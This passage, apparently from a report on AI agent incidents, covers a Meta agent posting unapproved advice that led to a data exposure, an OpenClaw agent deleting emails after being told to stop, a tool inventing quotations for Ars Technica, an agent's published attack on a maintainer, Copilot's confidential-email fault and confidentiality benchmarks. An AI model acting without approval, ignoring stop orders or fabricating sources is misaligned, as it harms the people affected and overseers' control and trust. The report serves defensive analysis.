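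A company has fewer excuses because it can put its name and a complaints address on the agent's profile and make one employee responsible for what the agent publishes. That employee must be able to remove posts and switch the agent off, which the Google employee who tried to help Starbuck could not do. The employee must also be willing to act. By the operator's account, Rathbun did report to a human supervisor, who usually replied by leaving the matter to the agent.

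### The invented quotations

On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the affair, Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*. It presented three passages as quotations from Shambaugh's blog, but he had never written them. One was a warning that AI agents could "generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale".

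The reporter Benj Edwards took responsibility. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he said he had been working in bed with a fever and had used an experimental tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code to "extract relevant verbatim source material". Particle.news' *Ars Technica Retracts Story After AI-Fabricated Quotes Were Attributed to a Source* reports that he had also used ChatGPT and had not verified the text. Edwards said his co-author, Kyle Orland, had no part in the error.

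Shambaugh offers a likely explanation. His blog blocks AI programs, so a tool that couldn't open the page may have made up plausible quotations instead of reporting the failure. If so, it made up what it couldn't find, much as the headphone shop's agent did when it found no rule on opened boxes.

The quotations would not have looked suspicious to an editor, because they expressed views that Shambaugh plausibly held and appeared alongside remarks from the GitHub discussion that he did not dispute. The article linked to the blog, but evidently nobody at the site checked the quotations against it before publication.

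Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published on 15 February, called the invented quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and contrary to the site's written policy. The site had reviewed its recent work and found no other cases. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says the policy requires clear labels on AI-generated material. A labelling rule would probably not have caught this mistake, because Edwards, by his own account, was using the tool to copy Shambaugh's words and so would have seen nothing to label.

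Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Ars Technica withdrew the whole article and later dismissed Edwards. Ars Technica wrote in its retraction notice, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, that the article "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh asked Ars Technica to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction, because some readers already doubted the attack itself. A company that corrects an agent's mistake should therefore name the false statement. Shambaugh still thought accountability had worked properly, because readers knew whom to blame and the publisher admitted the error within two days.

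The invented quotations probably did Shambaugh's reputation little harm, because they happened to make him sound reasonable. A false quotation in which he admitted to being afraid of AI would have seemed to confirm the agent's attack. In *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), the US Supreme Court recognised that a made-up quotation can defame the person it is attributed to.

### Checking every quotation

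A spot check is not enough to reliably catch invented quotations. The article attributed seven passages to Shambaugh, four from GitHub and three from his blog. An editor who checked one at random would have had a 57% chance (4/7) of missing the three invented ones, and an editor who checked two would have had a 29% chance (4/7 × 3/6).

Software can check every quotation without a language model. It saves a copy of each source and searches it for the words the draft puts in quotation marks. If it couldn't open the source, as may have happened with Shambaugh's blog, it has nothing to compare and must reject the quotation. It should ignore differences such as straight and curly apostrophes, or it will reject many genuine quotations and staff will start to override it.

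A match shows only that the words appear in the source. The GitHub discussion had 45 comments from various people, so the software also has to record who wrote each one. Otherwise it might approve the agent's words as a quotation from Shambaugh. Someone still has to judge whether a genuine quotation is misleading without the sentence that follows it.

The same check would suit a company's agent that quotes a customer's complaint in a report or a supplier's promise in an email. It would not catch a paraphrase that misrepresents the complaint or promise, which could be caught by a grounding check or a person who reads the original.

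## Meta's internal agent and the two-hour data exposure

In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta posted wrong technical advice on an internal forum. An engineer followed the advice, and for almost two hours employees could open company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Like MJ Rathbun, the agent posted without its user's approval. It probably never accessed the exposed data itself.

### From a forum question to a Sev 1 alert

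Jyoti Mann reported the incident in The Information, a technology news site, using internal messages and Meta's incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on the forum, and a software engineer gave it to an in-house agent similar to the OpenClaw software that ran Rathbun. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer should have seen that answer.

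An employee then acted on it. According to OODA Loop's summary of the press coverage, this was the same person who had asked the question. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made data public. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta also said the data had not leaked outside the company. These statements leave open whether employees opened files they should not have seen.

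Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, put much of the responsibility on people. He told The Verge that a disclaimer had identified the agent as a bot, and that the engineer who followed its advice could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". He has a point, since a human colleague could have posted the same bad advice, though The Verge notes that a colleague might have tested it first. Like a label on Cursor's support bot, the disclaimer could tell readers that an answer came from a bot but could not show them that this one was wrong.

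### Bad advice or an unauthorised change

Some accounts suggest the agent exposed the data itself. VentureBeat wrote that it "operated with privileged access" and took actions its operator had not approved. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the incident to an agent that gave inaccurate advice and "acted without approval".

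The better sources support a narrower account, in which the agent posted advice and a person changed the access. Mann also begins by blaming an agent for "taking action without approval", but the action Mann then describes is the forum post. Clayton said on the record that the agent did nothing except answer a question. VentureBeat gave no separate evidence that the agent had changed anything, and acknowledged that nobody had publicly explained the exposure in forensic detail.

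Meta has an interest in blaming an engineer rather than its own software, so Clayton's word alone would not settle this. Mann's report is stronger evidence because it draws on internal documents. Knowles describes a different sequence, in which the engineer questioned the agent directly, but a person still carried out the steps.

VentureBeat compares the incident to a "confused deputy", a trusted program tricked into misusing its powers. On the narrower account, the comparison fits the engineer better than the agent, because the engineer had the power to expose the data.

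### A leak through someone else's access

In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, head of the safety firm RAIDS AI, said the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach", only a person who trusted its output.

The question asked at Meta and the agent's answer are not public, but a hypothetical case shows how such an exposure can happen. A program that produces a weekly report stops with the message "permission denied" because its account can't read a table of customer records. An engineer asks an agent for help. The agent has never read the table, but it finds that the program's account belongs to a group called "all engineering" and suggests letting that group read the table. The engineer makes the change, the report runs, and 6,000 engineers can now read the customer records.

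The engineer tested the advice by running the report. But that test can't detect the mistake, because the error message disappears whether access goes to the right account or to too many people. Someone would have to check separately who else can now read the table.

Workplace assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot commonly limit their searches to files the user may open. That safeguard would not help here, because the agent never reads the records. A ban on agents making security changes, like the one at Dayos, would not help either, because the engineer makes the change by hand. A grounding check might catch the bad advice, but only if the company's documents are correct.

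Amazon reported a similar problem in March 2026. It said that one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and that none of the outages involved AI-written code. The extent of the problem is disputed, because Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted this before a meeting.

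### Why the first approval did not hold

Meta's agent should have had its user's approval before posting, but it was able to post without it. The published accounts do not establish whether the software was supposed to ask for approval, whether the engineer had told the agent to wait, or whether the engineer had only assumed it would wait.

An AI agent can easily lose a written instruction to wait for approval. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI division, asked an OpenClaw agent to review her inbox and confirm before acting. According to VentureBeat, which could not verify the incident independently, the agent started deleting emails and kept going after three messages telling it to stop, so she had to rush to another device to halt it. Yue believed that context compaction had removed her instruction. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once,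 so during a long task the software shortens the earlier part of the conversation.

An approval step in software does not depend on the model's memory. When the agent calls the posting tool, the software shows the user the draft and posts it only after the user clicks "approve". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that major agent platforms are converging on this design, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action until a person's decision is recorded.

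The approval also has to apply to the exact action. If the user approves a draft and the agent then changes a line, the software should require approval again.

Even a working approval step might not have prevented the leak at Meta. The engineer would have seen a plausible technical answer and a harmless-looking request to post it on an internal forum. The danger arose only when somebody used the answer to change who could access the data. That change was a better point for a second approval, because software could then have determined who would gain access. It isn't publicly known whether Meta required approval for the change.

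### How carefully people review requests

Three experiments from 2026 measured how often people approve requests they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one unsafe request, the agent asks to send a file to a company's auditor, an approved recipient. The user has allowed the auditor to see only summary totals, but several steps earlier the agent copied the raw invoices into the file. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages.

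The third experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers to use Claude Code, its programming agent, and replaced one approval request per session with a clearly dangerous command.

| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Bad requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, basic prompt | 6 of 12 | 55% |
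| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Anthropic | One per session | 86% |

The studies used different people and tasks, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Yan's figure also includes a call to an airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed and many would consider helpful. Without that call, the figure falls to 32%.

Still, people did much worse when bad requests were rare, as they presumably are in ordinary work. The testers also got worse with repetition, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automatic check. But its usage data is consistent with these results, with users approving 97% of permission requests.

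*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes poor review partly to this kind of fatigue and partly to two biases. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with it more readily if they see it before forming their own view. An engineer who asks an agent because they don't know the answer is exposed to both biases.

Many approval prompts also give people little information on which to base a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The engineer in the hypothetical case might likewise see a group's name but not that it has 6,000 members.

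### A better screen or a second reviewer

Hossain and colleagues tested an approval screen that shows the user's original restriction and explains the action's effect in one sentence, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows. People approved 24% of unsafe requests with this screen, compared with 55% with the basic prompt. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%. Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from the extra information, since a plain log of the same facts reduced the rate to 32.5%. The difference between the log and the screen could be chance.

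A company might instead keep its basic prompt and add a second reviewer. If the two reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would approve an unsafe request about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), compared with 24% for one reviewer with the better prompt. The staff time would be about the same, since the median decision took 16 seconds with the basic prompt and 33 with the better one. With two reviewers and the better prompt, the figure would fall to about 6% (0.24 × 0.24), again assuming independent mistakes.

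The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because two engineers who read the same confident answer from an agent may both believe it. Anthropic's experiment offers some evidence that mistakes overlap, although it compared people with software. Its automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught only six of those. At their usual rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16.

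The second reviewer should therefore be someone with a different concern, such as the person responsible for the customer records. That person only needs to decide whether 6,000 engineers should be able to read the table, and doesn't need to know why the report failed. They should see the question about access before the agent's explanation so they can form their own view.

Amazon introduced a second reviewer after an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times blamed the outage on Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, while Amazon blamed an engineer's role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon announced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems its customers use, but The Stack observes that it did not specify who counts as a peer. The review may add little if any nearby colleague can do it.

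### Checking who gains access

To avoid tiring reviewers, the company should send them only changes that let more people see data. Software can find these by comparing who can read the table before and after a proposed change. If 12 analysts can already read it, and the change would open it to the 6,000-person engineering group that includes them, the change adds 5,988 people. The software holds the change and shows that number to the person responsible for the records. A change that only removes people goes through without this review.

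The comparison has to cover indirect access, because adding a person to a group or moving a file into a shared folder can expose data without changing the file's own permissions. It should also add up small changes over time, because ten requests that each give access to 50 people expose the data as widely as one request that gives access to 500.

An automatic check can also compare the access someone asked for with the access they are about to get. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full control over the whole account. The check flagged the mismatch. But that check reviews the agent's actions, so it would miss a change that an engineer makes by hand on the agent's advice. A company needs to put the check in the system that grants access, so that it covers people as well as agents.

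Such a check could help with exposures unrelated to an agent's advice. In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that Meta had left data collected from employees' laptops open to anyone inside the company. Staff believed the data included keystrokes and the contents of screens.

Software should refuse some changes automatically instead of sending them to a reviewer. Yan let another group of participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions outside its task, the participants approved 67% of them. If a company has decided never to open customer records to a whole department, its software should refuse that change, and exceptions should go through a separate procedure.

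### Taking the access back

Automatic reversal limits the damage when a bad change gets through. The software saves the old list of people who can read the records and makes any wider access temporary. If the person responsible for the records does not confirm the change within, say, 15 minutes, the software restores the old list. At Meta, this could have cut the exposure from almost two hours to about 15 minutes, provided nobody had confirmed the change by mistake.

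Access is well suited to this because restoring a list of readers is much easier than recovering deleted data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' requests, recommends making it clearer to users which actions are reversible. But the label "reversible" would mislead users here if it implied that the leak could be undone. An employee can copy a customer list in a minute, and an internal search tool may keep a copy of whatever it indexed while the table was open.

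If the engineer's report runs at night and nobody confirms the change, the timer will also cause the report to fail again the next week. The reviewer should therefore be able to narrow the change, as well as accept or reject it. In this case, the right correction is to give access only to the account that runs the report, which the agent should have suggested at the start.

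## Microsoft 365 Copilot and confidential email

At Meta, an engineer's change gave employees access to data they should not have seen. A workplace assistant can expose a file without such a change if too many people already had access to it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, had 15 million paid seats in February 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

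That month, news sites reported that Copilot had been summarising emails that companies had labelled confidential and configured the software to exclude. The fault got a lot of attention, but it probably exposed restricted information to fewer people than improperly shared files do.

### What the assistant may read

When an employee asks Copilot what the company has agreed with a customer, Copilot uses the employee's own permissions to search a prebuilt index of the company's emails, files and chats. Microsoft says an item can appear in an answer only if the person asking already has permission to open it, so a director and a trainee may get different answers to the same question.

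The second check uses sensitivity labels, which are markings such as "Confidential" that people or software attach to files and emails. A company can write a rule, which Microsoft calls a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, that stops Copilot from using the contents of any item with a chosen label. Copilot may still list the item among its sources.

A label can also encrypt a file and limit what each person may do with it. If an employee has permission to view the text but not copy it, Copilot links to the file without summarising it. However, Microsoft notes that the person who applied the encryption always keeps the right to copy, so only the data-loss rule keeps Copilot away from emails that the user wrote and encrypted.

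Office 365 for IT Pros, a site for administrators of Microsoft's software, tested the rule on a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That reply is harmless when the person asking wrote the message, but an employee who sees a file called "Leeds office closure" among the sources can learn most of the confidential information from the title alone.

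The rule does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025, and a change to it can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. It originally covered only files in SharePoint, where companies keep shared documents, and OneDrive, where employees keep their own. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored, due to reach customers by May 2026.

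### The fault in Sent Items and Drafts

Microsoft issued service alert CW1226324 about the fault on 3 February 2026. According to the alert, as quoted by Windows Central, Copilot Chat was summarising emails even though they "have a sensitivity label applied and a DLP policy is configured". Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. It did not disclose when the mistake entered the code.

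The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, based partly on a log of Microsoft's alerts, reports that Microsoft identified the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the problem. A week later, Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January. Office 365 for IT Pros says customers first reported it that day, but The Stack found it unclear whether the date refers to the first reports or to an update that broke the rule. If customers first reported the fault on 21 January, it may have begun earlier.

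Microsoft took much longer to roll out the fix to everyone than to write it. On 19 February it was still expecting "full remediation" by its next update, and TechInformed reports that on 20 February the fix had reached most of the affected systems. Some customers may therefore have had the fault for 30 days or more. Microsoft also told the press that it had deployed a "configuration update" worldwide for business customers.

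The number of affected companies and emails is not public. Microsoft told the press that the fault affected only emails users had written themselves, in the Drafts and Sent Items folders of desktop Outlook. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in those folders, since a reply often includes the message it answers. But the user would normally have received that message already.

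### Whether anything leaked

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft as saying that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". This is believable because Copilot was showing people their own emails. By Microsoft's account, then, the bug was a failed safeguard rather than an internal leak.

Microsoft's further claim that its "data protection policies remained intact" is harder to accept. The rules were still in customers' settings but had stopped working for two folders. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that the real question was whether the AI, not the user, was authorised to process the emails. A law firm that had promised to keep a client's papers out of AI tools, for example, would have broken that promise even if none of its staff learned anything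 new.

A failed rule can also lead to a leak when someone shares what Copilot has written. Suppose a manager sends the personnel department a confidential email about two members of her team who will lose their jobs, then asks Copilot to draft a message to the team about next quarter. The rule should keep the email out of the draft. If it fails, the draft might mention a smaller team, and a manager in a hurry might send it, giving her team information that she was entitled to read but they were not. No such case has come to light, but Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organisations.

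### A test message in every folder

Office 365 for IT Pros argues that Microsoft should have found the fault before release, because confidential messages obviously end up in Sent Items and the fault is easy to test for. Companies can run the same test by putting a labelled message about an invented project in each place Copilot searches and asking Copilot about it every day.

When one employee emails another, the sender has a copy in Sent Items and the recipient has one in the Inbox. The fault did not appear to affect folders such as the Inbox, so a test that used only the Inbox would have missed it. Each test message should therefore have its own project name and contain a made-up fact, such as a launch date. If Copilot's answer includes that fact, the rule has failed in that folder. If the answer shows only that a message exists, the rule is working as designed.

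If the test fails, a customer can turn Copilot off for the staff who handle the most sensitive emails until Microsoft fixes the code and the test passes again.

### Files shared too widely

In a TikTok sketch from December 2026, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises her to plan around her job ending in February. The sketch is fictional, but *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity as saying that the firm has seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who should not have had it. Bargury gave no number, and Zenity sells software that monitors agents.

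His explanation is sound, though. Companies relied on the effort of searching to keep curious employees out, and software removes that effort. A site may be open to the whole company, or to a group whose membership nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks for companies that deploy Copilot.

Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* blames the oversharing on poor data management, not a bug in Copilot. That is the right cause, because Copilot follows existing permissions. But a company still makes the problem worse if it turns on a powerful search tool before checking those permissions.

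It is hard to say how much worse, because the available figures come largely from companies with something to sell. *Microsoft Copilot Is Reading Your Confidential Emails*, an article by the security vendor Bastion, reports that 16% of business-critical data is overshared, with an average of 802,000 files at risk per organisation. That average depends heavily on the size of the organisations and what counted as "at risk", and it doesn't show how many of the files anyone opened.

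Harmonic Security's *The Security Blueprint for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, also from a vendor, cites a 2023 Microsoft report in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. That report covered cloud permissions in general, so it is weak evidence about office documents. The Harmonic article also cites a Gartner finding that, among organisations that had had an AI security or privacy incident, 60% reported that an insider had compromised data.

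A company can get a better figure for itself by drawing 200 files at random from those that all staff can open and asking the people responsible for them whether all staff should have access. If 12 files should be restricted, the estimate is 6% (likely range about 3% to 10%), or about 3,000 out of 50,000 such files. The company should also check what the 12 files contain, since one salary list can do more harm than a hundred old meeting notes.

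### The intern's question

In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, a personnel manager gave all staff access to a folder so that a colleague could print something. The manager forgot to remove the access and later left the company. The folder contains a list of salaries and a memo that freezes hiring until next autumn.

Three years later, an intern asks Copilot what she might earn if she stayed on and whether her team is hiring. Copilot finds both files and tells her what two named colleagues earn and that hiring is frozen. The answer would pass a grounding check because everything in it is true.

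The folder may well have gone unnoticed until then. Suppose each employee had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of finding it by accident. The chance that none of the 1,000 employees did so in three years is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If 2% of employees now ask Copilot about pay each year, 20 people a year could receive the salaries. Outsiders can also cause a leak by planting text that an assistant reads, but in this example employees' ordinary questions are enough.

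The table shows what happens if the company uses each control by itself.

| Control | Copilot's answer to the intern | Can she open the files herself? |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired permissions | Finds nothing in the folder | No |
| Label with a data-loss rule | No salaries, but perhaps a link to the file | Yes |
| Label with encryption for personnel staff only | No salaries | No |
| Site excluded from search | Finds nothing in the folder | Yes, if she has the link |
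| Separate index for the personnel department | Finds nothing, if the folder is in that index | Yes, if she has the link |
| Access log | Gives the salaries and the hiring freeze | Yes |

### Repairing the permissions

Restricting the folder to the personnel department is the best control, because it also blocks access through ordinary search, a forwarded link and any other agent that uses the same permissions. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step* (2026) recommends doing this early to give administrators time to set up the other controls.

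The hard part is finding a folder that everyone has forgotten. Microsoft's recommended steps include making sure every site has a valid owner, cleaning up unused sites and identifying sites with overshared content. Checking for valid owners could help here if the manager who left was the site's only owner. The company could also list everything that all 1,000 employees can open and search it for words such as "salary".

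Closing the folder might lock out a payroll clerk in another department who needs it, so the company should first check who has opened it recently. It also has to look for copies, because a new permission on the folder doesn't apply to a spreadsheet that someone saved elsewhere.

### Labelling the files

A data-loss rule would keep the salaries out of Copilot's answer, but the intern could still click on the link and read them, because the rule restricts only Copilot and she has permission to open the file. Encryption prevents this if it gives only personnel staff the right to view the file.

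Both measures require a label on the file itself. Labelling the site "Confidential" isn't enough, because files don't inherit a site's label. Forgotten files are probably unlabelled, so the company would need software to find and label salary data automatically. Such software will miss some files and label some harmless ones, as the clinic's keyword filter would have done with doctors' titles.

### Taking sites out of the search

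Microsoft lets administrators hide chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot and company-wide search. The files stay in the index because legal searches and retention rules rely on it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) explains that each file gets a flag that makes Copilot ignore it, and that data-loss rules work the same way.

A flag protects a file only if every part of the software that reads the index checks the flag. Any part that skips the check can still read the text. Something like this may have happened with the labelled emails, although "code issue" could describe many other mistakes.

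Hiding a site doesn't change who can open it. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* adds that the feature does not work for OneDrive and that overusing it can make search and Copilot perform worse. Files that an employee had recently used could still turn up. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it would tighten this, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) notes that employees with access can still open the files directly. The personnel department would also lose Copilot's help with its own hidden documents.

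For the intern's folder, the larger problem is that an administrator has to know which site to hide. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* avoids this by limiting company-wide search and Copilot to a list of approved sites, although employees can still use Copilot with files they own or have opened before. Nobody would have approved a forgotten folder, so Copilot would not have found it for the intern. Copilot would also miss many useful documents, so Microsoft seems right to offer the setting as a way to gain time while a company reviews its permissions.

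### An index for each department

Copilot filters its search results by who is asking. A company that builds its own agent could instead create a separate index for each department, plus a common one for material such as holiday rules. A marketing intern's agent would connect only to the marketing and common indexes, so it could not retrieve a salary list from the personnel index even if the list's permissions were wrong.

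This protects against a faulty filter better than a flag does, but only if the file is in the right index. If the manager had put the folder on a general site called "Resources", the software would have copied the salaries into the index everyone shares.

Departments are also a crude way to divide information. A recruiter in the personnel department shouldn't necessarily see what the directors earn, so the agent still needs to check individual permissions within each index. Some legitimate questions need information from several departments, such as whether the budget covers replacing someone who is leaving. When an employee changes jobs or the company deletes a file, the software has to update the right index promptly. For most companies, a separate index makes sense for a few kinds of records, such as pay and legal disputes, but not for every department.

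### Reading the logs

An access log could help the company find out who else had received the salaries, though it would not have stopped Copilot from answering the intern. Software could also flag a file that suddenly gets readers from many departments. If the salary list had no readers for three years and then eight in a month, someone should check its permissions.

Microsoft's audit log records Copilot's searches but not the wording of questions and answers, which administrators have to look up with other tools. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* also reports that Copilot drew criticism the previous September over a glitch that allowed false audit logs.

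The company needs to limit who can read these records, because they can show that a particular employee has asked about redundancy or sick leave. It should also use them to correct the folder, not to punish the intern, who asked a reasonable question and didn't open anything she was barred from.

### When several people read the answer

Checking the permissions of the person who asks a question protects files only if nobody else sees the answer. In Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, an assistant called Channel Agent answers questions in a group's shared channel. It checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of the other members. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent could therefore summarise files that some members aren't allowed to open. The person asking gets a warning, and administrators can turn the agent off, but they can't use a data-loss prevention rule to make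 it leave out labelled files.

An agent that answers questions in a team channel could cause an internal leak even when every permission is set correctly. If a manager asks about next year's budget, the agent could use a file that only managers may open and post the answer where the whole team can read it.

The software could avoid this by using only files that every member may open, but in a large group that would rule out many files. If each of 20 members can open 95% of the relevant files, and the gaps are unrelated, only about 36% of the files are open to all 20 (0.95²⁰). In practice the gaps overlap, so the loss would be smaller, but a single new member from outside the company could make most files unusable. A better default would be to send the answer privately to the manager whenever it draws on a file that some members can't open, so that she could decide what to tell the team.

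## Simulated offices as a test of confidentiality

A permission check controls what a workplace assistant reads, but not what it writes or who sees it, so confidential facts can still end up in the wrong message. Nobody knows how often this happens in real companies, since people who receive an email containing something they shouldn't see have little reason to report it. Researchers have therefore built simulated offices, where an agent carries out ordinary tasks with access to invented emails, files and customer records. They count how often confidential facts appear in the agent's messages.

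### When a flow of information is proper

Many of these tests draw on *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. The theory treats a flow of information as proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. It describes each flow by its subject (the person or company the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the norm that governs the transfer, such as a patient's expectation that a doctor will keep a diagnosis private.

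Changing one of the five can turn a proper flow of information into a leak. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee's medical appointment. It is appropriate for HR to know about it, but a colleague arranging a meeting needs to know only that the employee is busy from 10 to 11.

An employee's access rights are therefore not enough to determine what an agent may do with a file. In a hypothetical case, an HR manager asks an agent to check a file of planned pay rises. Later that day, she asks it to email the sales department a summary of next year's hiring plan. She is allowed to open both files and to email Sales, so every permission check passes. But the agent still has the pay file in its memory, and it adds to the summary that two sales managers will get 12% rises.

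*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls access control a "gate" because it only allows or denies the agent's use of a resource. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, still treats this gate as the primary control because it limits exposure before any leak can occur.

### Customers who ask for confidential data

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of agents that talk to customers. It uses two mock companies created in the customer-records software sold by Salesforce, the researchers' employer. The company that sells to other businesses has 29,101 records, and about two-thirds of the sales professionals who tried it rated its data realistic.

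In the confidentiality part, a customer asks for information the agent should refuse to give. Each company has 240 such requests, divided equally among other customers' private details, internal figures such as how long staff take to handle a case, and company knowledge such as the unpublished criteria for judging a sales lead. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had clearly refused.

With the usual system prompt, none of the nine models refused more than about 2% of the requests in single exchanges. Huang and colleagues then added rules telling the agent to decline all three kinds of request. To measure how much the rules hurt performance, they compared how well the agents did on two legitimate customer tasks with and without them. The table shows the results for five of the nine models at the company that sells to businesses.

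| Model | Confidential requests refused, without and with the rules | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% → 62.9% | 8.5% → 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% → 37.5% | 18.1% → 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% → 34.2% | 12.2% → 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% → 24.2% | 38.8% → 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% → 1.7% | 20.6% → 22.5% |

Huang and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between confidentiality and task success. Their figures support this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but average task success across all nine models fell only from 15.5% to 14.7%. The drop was larger, from 20.1% to 17.6%, when the customer revealed the request over several messages. In those conversations, the agents refused only about 20% of confidential requests, compared with 25% in single exchanges.

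More worryingly, the rules achieved little. Most models still failed to refuse most of the requests, even though the rules named the three categories in the test and gave examples such as handling times and lead criteria.

An agent that fails to refuse a request does not necessarily leak data, however. The judge gave the same mark to an agent that revealed a customer's address and to one that searched for it, found nothing and said so. These agents completed few of their legitimate tasks, so many of their answers to confidential requests were probably wrong or empty too. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) has a better way to measure the balance between completing legitimate tasks and avoiding harm. Each task has an authorised and an unauthorised version, and an agent passes only if it completes the first and does no harm in the second, so an agent that refuses everything fails.

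The setting also makes leaks easier than they would be at a sensible company, which would not let a public chat agent search every customer's orders. Limiting the search to the customer's own account would prevent most leaks of other people's details, but that remedy isn't available when the user is allowed to read everything the agent finds.

### Secrets beside the facts a task needs

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case. The study, by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Microsoft, is the source of the widely reported violation rate of "up to 51%". In each of its 125 tasks, an employee asks an agent to write to someone. The tasks are divided equally between messages to superiors, subordinates, peers, other parts of the organisation and outsiders.

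In one task, a manager wants to send Ethan, a programmer, a summary of quality problems in his recent code. The agent searches the manager's email, chat and notes. In each task, the simulated tools contain four items that the message needs and four related items that the recipient should not see. The manager is allowed to read all eight.

Another language model then checks which items appear in the final message. The *violation rate* is the share of tasks in which at least one sensitive item appears. *Leakage* is the share of all sensitive items that appear, and *conveyance* is the share of essential items that appear. Six of the nine models are shown here.

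| Model | Violation rate | Leakage | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 42.6% | 22.0% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |

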